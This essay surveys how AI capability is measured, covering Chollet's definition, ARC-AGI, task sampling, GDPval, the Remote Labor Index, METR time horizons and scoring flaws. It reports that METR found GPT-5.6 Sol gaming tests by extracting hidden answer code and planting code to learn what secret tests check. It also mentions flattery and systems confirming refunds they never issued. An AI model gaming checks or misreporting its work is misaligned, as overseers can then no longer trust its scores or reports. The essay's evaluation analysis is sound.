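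*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) concludes that human intelligence is specialised. People can find a nearly shortest route through a few points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. They are good at packing shapes in two dimensions but practically helpless in four. Chollet compares this to physical fitness, since a fit person can run, swim and climb but can't survive on Venus.

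*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares Google's self-driving system with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with no knowledge of Earth, so a passenger would be much safer with Google's system. The best agent on average over all environments can be a bad choice for the one environment we live in. Chollet therefore recommends measuring AI systems against human abilities on tasks that matter to people.

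### Learning efficiently

Chollet still doesn't want to define general ability with a list of skills, because developers can produce skill without intelligence. They can write the solution into the program or train it on unlimited examples. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can often use an unfamiliar character well on the first try.

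He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technical detail, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and a system's intelligence is its average over a chosen range of tasks. *Value* is how much we care about the task. *Skill* is the level the system must reach. *Generalisation difficulty* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the system has to go beyond what worked in training. *Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system had at the start, and *experience* is the relevant new information it received while learning.

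Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a value of 1, a required skill of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2, so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The other needs 0.5, so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The system that needed less experience counts as twice as intelligent on this task, even though both can do it equally well.

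Chollet's definition can conflict with what a developer would ordinarily call an improvement. Suppose version B is version A with a large amount of medical knowledge added. Most doctors would prefer B, but the formula counts the added knowledge as prior knowledge, which lowers B's score on medical tasks. The definition is meant to separate learning ability from what a system has already learned, so the lower score isn't a mistake, but it means a developer can't use the formula alone to decide which version is better at human skills.

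The formula also shares two problems with universal intelligence. Chollet measures prior knowledge, experience and difficulty by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. And somebody has to choose the range of tasks and the value of each one. He calls these values subjective, and he would give no value to tasks irrelevant to people.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet turned his definition into a benchmark of coloured puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within three attempts. In one task, the rule is to continue a diagonal line until it meets a red obstacle and then make it bounce off.

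The benchmark is designed to control each part of the formula. The puzzles use no language and require only basic knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that objects hold together. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers should not help, and 200 of the 1,000 tasks are private. Chollet reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task, and he thought no existing machine-learning method could make much progress on them. But in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

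ARC-AGI-2 also used static puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers wanted the third version to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of small interactive environments, similar to video games, without instructions, so the player has to press things and see what happens. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early set of six games, each with eight to ten levels, in which every new level adds something to learn.

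A program could take up to 96,000 steps in one of these early games if it used its time evenly, so it could solve some levels by trying a huge number of actions. The organisers ranked programs by the levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. In the full version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the score depends on how efficiently a system plays compared with humans, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the system solved 60% of the environments.

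People can solve all of the environments, according to the foundation's tests. The best AI score in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software around a model during a test. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, but the 62.7% is the score to compare with the earlier ones.

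### What the rise in scores shows

An increase from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is far too large to be luck, so AI systems probably became much better at working out unfamiliar games. But the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it has described ARC-AGI-3 as a way to identify what AI systems still lack. On that reading, the rise means that one known weakness has become much smaller.

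It is harder to say whether the systems became better learners in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by everything a system knew beforehand, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions it takes during the test. Some of the early games were public, and developers could have built thousands of similar ones for training. A system with that much practice would need fewer actions in a new game even if its ability to learn had stayed the same, so the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from practice.

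Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. Chollet suggested in 2019 that a program as good as people at ARC-AGI-1 could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative. The gap doesn't refute him, because ARC-AGI-3 requires exploring games rather than learning from demonstrations. But both benchmarks aim to test efficient learning from the same kind of basic knowledge, and the near-perfect result on one did not carry over to the other. The two scores give some support to Aguilera Briones's warning that this approach may measure a talent for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

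Cost also complicates the comparison, because a system that is cheap to run doesn't necessarily learn quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey treats this as support for Chollet's definition, but its analysis concerns the cost of running a system rather than how much information the system needs, which is what his definition covers. He mentions computing costs only as something that other definitions might include.

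Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) object in *On the Measure of a Model* that success on ARC-AGI doesn't predict what users care about. They compared models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that a model with a higher score was not necessarily more popular. The scores also didn't track results in question answering, extracting information from text and programming. This is a reasonable objection to using ARC-AGI as a general criterion, but a weaker one to Chollet's definition, since he never claimed that the fastest learner must already have the most skills. Popularity is also an imperfect standard because users can like flattery, as they did when OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o.

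### Average performance instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the idea of intelligence and measure *generality*, which they first define as a system's average performance over a range of tasks. They imagine three engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" for all three sports, but the sports make conflicting demands. The third optimises average performance across all three and does best.

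This doesn't require a theory of what intelligence is, and the range of tasks can change as people find new uses for AI. But somebody still has to decide how often each task appears in the average, which has the same effect as choosing weights. If 80% of the tasks are handball, a robot that is excellent at handball and hopeless at polo will score well.

Dhar and colleagues also notice that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. They therefore add a second measure of generality, based on how a system's success changes with difficulty. In their formula, ψ(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and m is the average difficulty weighted by success:

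S² = ∫ (h − m)² ψ(h) dh, generality = 1/S.

The idea is that a general system should succeed at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and then fail, instead of having scattered successes. But a developer can't use this number alone to decide which version is better. Suppose version A solves every task up to difficulty 1 and version B solves every task up to difficulty 10, and neither solves anything harder. B solves everything A does and more, yet S² is 1/12 for A and 1,000/12 for B, so A's generality is about 32 times as high. The developer would also need a measure of how much each version can do and a rule for weighing it against generality.

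### Nursing and negotiation

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. They answer that handling a difficult problem immediately depends on experience, not intelligence. This definition of intelligence is sensible, but a hospital choosing between two versions of an AI system needs the one that can already do the work.

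Chollet would reply that an efficient learner should easily acquire whatever skills it lacks. He deliberately leaves abilities such as reading and writing out of his tests, and the ARC puzzles avoid even arrows, because people have to learn what an arrow means. Much of nursing also has to be learned, including the names of drugs, the rules of a particular hospital and the ways people from different backgrounds express pain. These are products of history, and someone with only basic ideas about objects and numbers could not work them out, however clever they were.

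Negotiation is also harder to learn by trial and error than an ARC-AGI-3 game, so a system that learns such games quickly could still learn negotiation slowly. A player in the game can try an action, see the result and start again. A negotiator may wait months to find out whether an agreement was good, may never learn what the other side would have accepted, and can't repeat the meeting.

Researchers can test whether puzzle scores predict such skills. Chollet listed this as an open question in 2019 and proposed large studies of people first, then studies of AI systems once they could solve the puzzles. The comparisons by Dhar and colleagues are a start, but they don't include nursing or negotiation.

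## Choosing tasks that stand for the skills

Testers can measure a skill such as negotiation only by giving a system particular negotiations and judging how each one went. The score for any skill therefore depends on which tasks they choose, and a poor choice can make the worse of two versions score higher.

### From a skill to a set of tasks

In principle, testers first describe the *population*, meaning every situation in which somebody would use the skill. They then sample tasks from it and use the results to estimate performance across the whole population.

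Suppose the skill is calming angry customers, and testers pick 200 text chats with such customers at random from a shop's records. Version A handles 70% of them well and version B handles 80%. These estimates are probably within about six points of the true rates for the shop's chats. But suppose half of all angry customers phone instead, and A handles 70% of calls well while B handles only 40%. Then A succeeds with 70% of all angry customers and B with 60%, so A is better at the skill even though B wins the test. Testing 2,000 chats wouldn't have helped, because the sample would still have left out phone calls.

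*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The chat test fails on one aspect of construct validity, content validity, which requires the tasks to cover every important part of the skill.

The gap between sample and population is often less obvious than this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model may do well on those questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers, so the score doesn't show how well it would do on similar real-life problems.

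### When two tests of reasoning disagree

Suppose two benchmarks are both labeled "reasoning". One consists of school math word problems. In the other, the system reads a fictional conversation between several people and answers questions about what each of them believes. Version A of the system scores 70 on the first and 60 on the second, and version B scores 90 and 45.

One benchmark may be faulty. For example, many of the mathematics problems may have been in B's training data. Or the conversation test may depend partly on keeping track of a long text, and B may have lost points for that reason. Both benchmarks may also be sound, and "reasoning" may be one name for two abilities, in which case B improved at one and got worse at the other. We can't tell from the four scores which explanation is right, and comparing the benchmarks with a third one wouldn't settle it, because very few benchmarks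 have been properly checked for validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by comparing groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and sorted the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. Benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order and agree less with benchmarks for other concepts. The team dropped four benchmarks that no longer separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48 for the main analysis.

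Scores on the reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well with scores on the knowledge benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also found that they could predict individual answers almost as well with one ability score per model, covering both reasoning and knowledge, as with two separate scores. So if a new version does better on these reasoning tests, a developer can't be sure whether it reasons better or simply knows more.

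The answer format of a benchmark also affected how it ranked the models. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did. BBQ, which is labeled a test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons carelessly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Companies often publish no other bias result for a new commercial model, so readers could mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

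These correlations are less informative for comparing two versions of the same model. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything. Similarly, if children aged 4 to 16 took a spelling test and ran a race, both would rank them in much the same order. Two versions of one model are more like two children of the same age, where the better speller could easily be the slower runner.

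### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised the use of a few benchmarks as evidence of general ability. Bean and colleagues later checked how benchmark makers were handling this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated from 2018 to 2024, and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered the same set of questions about each one.

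- About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones.
- At least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to obtain. Only 17% drew any of their tasks at random from a defined population.
- About 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
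- Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

The exact percentages are uncertain, because two reviewers who independently read 46 of the papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting to these conferences, and some of those now matter a lot. But random sampling would still be rare even if the true figure were twice as high. Without it, a developer has little reason to expect a gain on the test to carry over to the other tasks in the population.

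Bean and colleagues also show that a benchmark's validity depends on what people use its score to claim. They judged GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for school mathematics. They were more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Skills that are easy to test

Benchmark makers have good reasons to prefer tasks that are easy to score. A mathematics problem with one right answer takes almost no effort to score, while a letter of condolence needs a thoughtful reader. In the review, 81% of benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking whether they exactly matched a stored answer, and only 13% used human ratings. Research on validity has the same bias. Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needed human scoring or more than one exchange with the model,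 which would exclude most realistic tests of comforting someone.

Once a skill has a benchmark, developers can try a change and keep it if the score rises. They can't do this for skills without a test, so we should expect those skills to improve more slowly. Tested skills are a poor sample of all skills because they were easier to measure and because developers have worked on them.

Benchmarks that cover only easily tested skills could be misleading. Suppose they cover 40 of 100 skills, and an update raises each of the 40 by 20 points. The benchmarks show a gain of 20 points whatever happens to the other 60 skills. The average over all 100 rises by 9.2 points if those 60 rise by 2 points each, but falls by 1 point if they fall by 15 points each.

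This argument doesn't prove that untested skills stay the same. Skills can share a mechanism, so training in mathematics might also make a system better at planning a wedding. The agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks is some evidence for this, but both are easy to test. We can only find out whether gains carry over to skills that are harder to test by testing at least a few of them. Huang and colleagues tested emotional support and found the loss of restraint in GPT-5 described earlier.

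People can also notice a weakness without being able to turn it into a test. Someone who works with a model every day may see that it fails to identify which parts of a messy problem matter, but find it hard to write 200 questions with correct answers that would show this. Developers can act on such complaints but can't use them to measure a small improvement from one version to the next.

### Taking tasks from paid work

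One proposal for making tests more representative is to use work that somebody has paid for. Two benchmarks from 2025 did this and produced very different results.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 across the nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI system's work with a professional's, without being told which was which.

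Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects, mainly from freelancers on Upwork. Each project comes with the client's instructions, any files needed for the work and the freelancer's final product. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

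| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, with main results from 220 | 240 |
| Average time for a professional | 7 to 9.5 hours, depending on the count | 28.9 hours |
| Median time | 4 hours (all tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Judges | Experts in the occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Average time per judgement | Over an hour | About 11 minutes |
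| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Both percentages count work that judges rated at least as good as a professional's. The best system differed between the two benchmarks, but this explains little of the gap. GPT-5, which both teams tested, matched or beat the professional in at least 39% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

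The second figure is now out of date. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the same figure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, compared with six projects at launch. This is a large improvement, but some of it may come from the better supporting software the Center gave the newer models.

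### Why the two results differ

The type of work is probably the main reason. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, whereas the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of animation, architecture, product design and game development. When the index launched, the few projects that AI systems completed mostly involved sound, images, written reports or code for interactive charts. Systems often failed when they had to look at something complicated and check their own work. In one failed project, a house changed its appearance from one picture to the next. Bengio and colleagues likewise list reasoning about physical space among the weaknesses of leading systems.

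The average freelance project also takes a person at least three times as long as the average GDPval task. Success rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks became longer, and a longer project gives a system more chances to make a mistake that spoils the whole product. On the Remote Labor Index, about 18% of the AI systems' submissions had corrupted or unusable files and about 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

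The judges may also have contributed to the gap. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of GDPval comparisons, while judges on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach on the Remote Labor Index because almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Nobody seems to have had the same judges score both sets of tasks, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the judges and how much from the tasks.

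The two results can both be right because they estimate success in different populations of tasks, and "economically valuable work" is too vague for us to know which population to use. A version that improved at spreadsheets and got worse at animation could score higher on GDPval and lower on the Remote Labor Index. On a third sample, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best system listed, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, which come from 55 sub-industries. These tasks come from professional life but were chosen to have verifiable outcomes, so the benchmark favours skills that are easy to test.

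### Work that neither sample includes

Both teams state what they left out. GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that require communication between people, extensive unwritten know-how or a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring because it involves the client, project management because it involves a team, and improving a website's search ranking because the judges would have to wait to see whether it worked.

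A sample of digital documents and designs can't show whether a new version has improved at physical or highly interpersonal tasks, which take up a large share of working time. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), the physical tasks that robots can already do, mostly in limited settings, take up 34% of working hours in the United States, so all physical work takes up more. About a fifth of working time goes to tasks that neither robots nor language models can yet help with, which are either highly interpersonal or need physical skills that robots lack.

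The sample may cover only part of a job it includes. A nursing professional quoted by Patwardhan and colleagues says the healthcare tasks captured the complexity of the role. The professional mentions listening to the physician, clinical accuracy and professional formatting, but does not mention dealing with patients.

Real jobs also leave more for the worker to find out than GDPval's tasks do, because GDPval's instructions normally contain all the necessary context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what it needed to know. A developer who tests only with the full instructions could fail to notice that a new version is much better at asking what the client wants.

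A sample of tasks based on wages or freelance fees can't include unpaid skills, such as bringing up your own child, keeping a friendship going for thirty years or sitting with a dying parent. Choosing occupations by total pay also gives more weight to the skills used in work that earns more in total, because that work is more likely to be in the test. Testers could instead use diaries of how people spend their days, which would give them a better population of tasks to sample from, but they would still need a way to judge whether an hour spent comforting a child had gone well.

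### When a test becomes too easy

Even a well-chosen set of tasks can stop being useful. Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the one problem no AI system had yet solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

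The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. Some answers marked wrong in 2025 may therefore have been right, but this can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system of 2025 had correctly solved all of those, its score would have been only about 47%.

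A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose version A solves 42 of the 43 problems and version B is far better at mathematics. B can gain at most one problem, or 2.3 points, over A. A third version that only corrected one careless mistake would gain just as much. If the answer key for the last problem were wrong, even that gain would be meaningless.

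In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. They recommend a steady supply of new tests, including some with fresh questions every month. But a higher score on this month's questions may only mean that they are easier than last month's. To compare two versions of a system properly, a developer has to give both the same new questions, which means keeping the old version available.

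Comparing systems directly can delay saturation. GDPval could replace its human professional baseline with a stronger AI system once most systems beat the human. Mazeika and colleagues already let judges choose the better of two AI submissions, which can show progress even when both would be unacceptable to a client. Direct comparison works well for a design or a report, where one good piece of work can be better than another, but it is less useful for a mathematics problem with a single correct answer, because two systems that both find it are tied.

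A saturated test can still reveal a loss. If GPT-6 Astra's successor solved only 30 of the 43 problems under the same conditions, its developers would have good reason to think something had gone wrong. Solving all 43 would show only that it could still do these problems.

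## Scoring the work and fixing the test conditions

After choosing the tasks, testers have to give each piece of finished work a numerical score. Suppose an online shop's software refunds the wrong amount when a customer returns part of an order, and testers ask an AI system to fix it. A test program runs the system's new code on 20 sample refunds, and the fix passes if all 20 are right.

The testers repeat this six times from a fresh start, and the system passes four times. They could score it 67%, the share of attempts that passed, or give full marks for passing at least once. The second rule would make sense for a developer who can run the tests and throw away the failures. A system that passes two times in three will pass at least once in six independent attempts more than 99% of the time. So the same system scores either 67% or close to 100% on this task, depending on the scoring rule.

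### What one point means

Testers can also compare the system's work with people's, using methods that produce different scales. They can count how many people the system outperforms, ask a judge whether its repair is better than an expert's, or time a person doing the same job.

| Scale | What one more point means | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | The system gets one more task in 100 right | Whether that task was easy or hard |
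| Percentile among people | It outperforms one more person in 100 | How much its work improved |
| Win rate against an expert | Judges prefer its work in one more comparison in 100 | Whether it wins or loses narrowly |
| Length of task, in hours | It completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour longer | What kind of work the tasks involve |

Points can differ in size even on the same scale. Suppose people's scores on a memory test follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 51st takes less than half a point on the test, but moving from the 98th to the 99th takes about four.

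A win rate depends on the opponent and on how testers count ties. GDPval counts ties in the system's favour, so a system that tied every comparison would score 100% without winning any.

Adding points from different scales gives meaningless results. Suppose version A answers 60% of mathematics questions correctly and completes half of the software tasks that take a person two hours. Version B answers 50% correctly and completes half of the software tasks that take a person two and a half hours. Adding percentages and hours puts A ahead, with 62 points to 52.5. Measuring the same tasks in minutes puts B ahead, with 200 points to 180. Adding two percentages can be meaningless too, because 70% on an easy quiz could be worse than most people's score.

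### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time people typically need for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

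1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the result is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates from experts or times from its own checks of the task.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
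4. The time horizon is the point where this curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply the curve falls. If h is four hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance with a four-hour task and a 20% chance with a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only one hour.

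AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can work alone for four hours. The system's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

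METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the result. The people METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new employee than for someone who knows the code well.

The horizon can be very different for other skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the idea to other tasks, including driving and using a computer. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. He put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

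These results suggest that human working time can't be a common unit for comparing versions across all skills, although the essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes the hope that it could be one for almost any task. A minute of making coffee and a minute of programming aren't equally hard for a machine, so an average of the two horizons would depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the testers included.

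Even within AI research, tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's scale makes AI systems look far more capable than they are at real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from who was timed, because an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster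 than METR's testers. The benchmark estimates are also extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured directly. But the choice of people alone can't explain a gap of more than 30 times, so Naam's warning against applying METR's hours to ordinary work seems right.

The horizon also depends on which tasks are in the pool. When METR (2026) changed its pool in January, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A developer therefore has to test the system on the same pool before and after the change.

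METR has also proposed measuring progress in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Unlike a pass mark, this scale gives credit for partial progress, but it only works when we can measure the improvement, and we have no unit for how much better one letter of condolence is than another.

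### Three results for the same system

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had found with any public model on the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests would check.

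METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. The confidence interval in the table is a range that allows for chance in the results.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If an earlier version had never cheated and had a horizon of ten hours, Sol's horizon would be 13% longer, seven times as long or more than 27 times as long.

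METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a developer who wants a system to do the job as asked. But Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly even though it cheated on them, so the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for finding faults in the test.

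METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement and its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing systems at software and research. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

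### When the scoring program is wrong

A scoring program can also make mistakes even when the AI doesn't cheat. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of 500 software problems, similar to the refund task, with tests that check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

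The 82 faulty problems already make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones that looked most suspicious. A system that repaired everything correctly might score only about 84%, unless its repairs happened to pass the flawed tests. In another audit in 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, to be broken.

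Faulty tests don't necessarily change which version wins. If they reject every repair from both versions, they only hide part of the difference. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training, which can help one version more than the other.

Suppose a test set has 100 programs to repair, and the tests for 30 of them accept only the original programmer's repair. Version A repairs 50 of the other 70 and reproduces 15 of the original repairs from its training data, so it scores 65. Version B repairs 60 of the other 70 and writes correct but different repairs for all 30 programs with faulty tests. It scores 60, although it repaired 90 programs and A repaired 65.

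The opposite mistake happens when code passes every test but is of little use, perhaps because it contains no explanation or breaks something the tests don't check. METR later found that AI systems did substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* emphasises that automatic scoring restricts testers to less open-ended tasks that require less judgement about what is valuable, a limitation METR had already acknowledged.

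### Work without an answer key

When someone has to read the work to score it, as with a letter of condolence, the score depends on the reader. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people might not agree on whether a real piece of work was done well. Even the experts who judged GDPval often disagreed.

Disagreement between judges is a smaller problem when each judge scores the work of both versions. If a strict teacher marks A's essays and a generous one marks B's, B could get higher marks for worse essays. If both teachers mark both sets without knowing which version wrote which, their strictness affects A and B equally. But this doesn't remove a preference that the judges share. If most judges like flattery, the more flattering version will win no matter how many judges the developer asks.

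For some skills, testers can measure the results of the work. To compare two versions as tutors, a school could randomly assign 200 pupils to A or B and give everyone the same exam a month later. If B's pupils average 68% and A's average 62%, B is probably the better tutor for that exam. The exam results would be much better evidence than a judge's opinion of the lessons, but they take longer to get and miss things like whether the pupils still enjoy the subject. The outcome of advice about a divorce could take years to see, and nobody would know how things would have gone with different advice.

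Judges often work from a *rubric*, a written list of what to look for. For a condolence letter, they might check whether it mentions something specific about the person who died, avoids unwanted advice and offers help the writer can give. A rubric makes judgements more consistent and easier to explain. But a letter can meet all three requirements and still sound cold, so someone has to decide how well the rubric describes a good letter.

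AI models can apply a rubric to thousands of letters for much less money than people can. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on the biases of AI judges, which tend to prefer long, fluent and confident answers as well as their own answers, and can be influenced by the order of the answers. Suppose versions A and B are equally good, but the judge picks whichever answer comes first 60% of the time. If B's answer always comes first, B will win 60% of the comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders brings this back to 50%, but it doesn't correct a preference for long answers.

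Quinn and colleagues were most concerned about *false passes*, in which the judge accepts a failed attempt as a success. For example, a customer-service system might politely confirm a refund it hasn't issued. False passes can make a version look better when its work hasn't improved. Suppose A and B each complete 60 of 100 tasks, but B describes its failures more convincingly. If the judge passes every success, along with 10% of A's failures and 30% of B's, A will score 64 and B will score 72.

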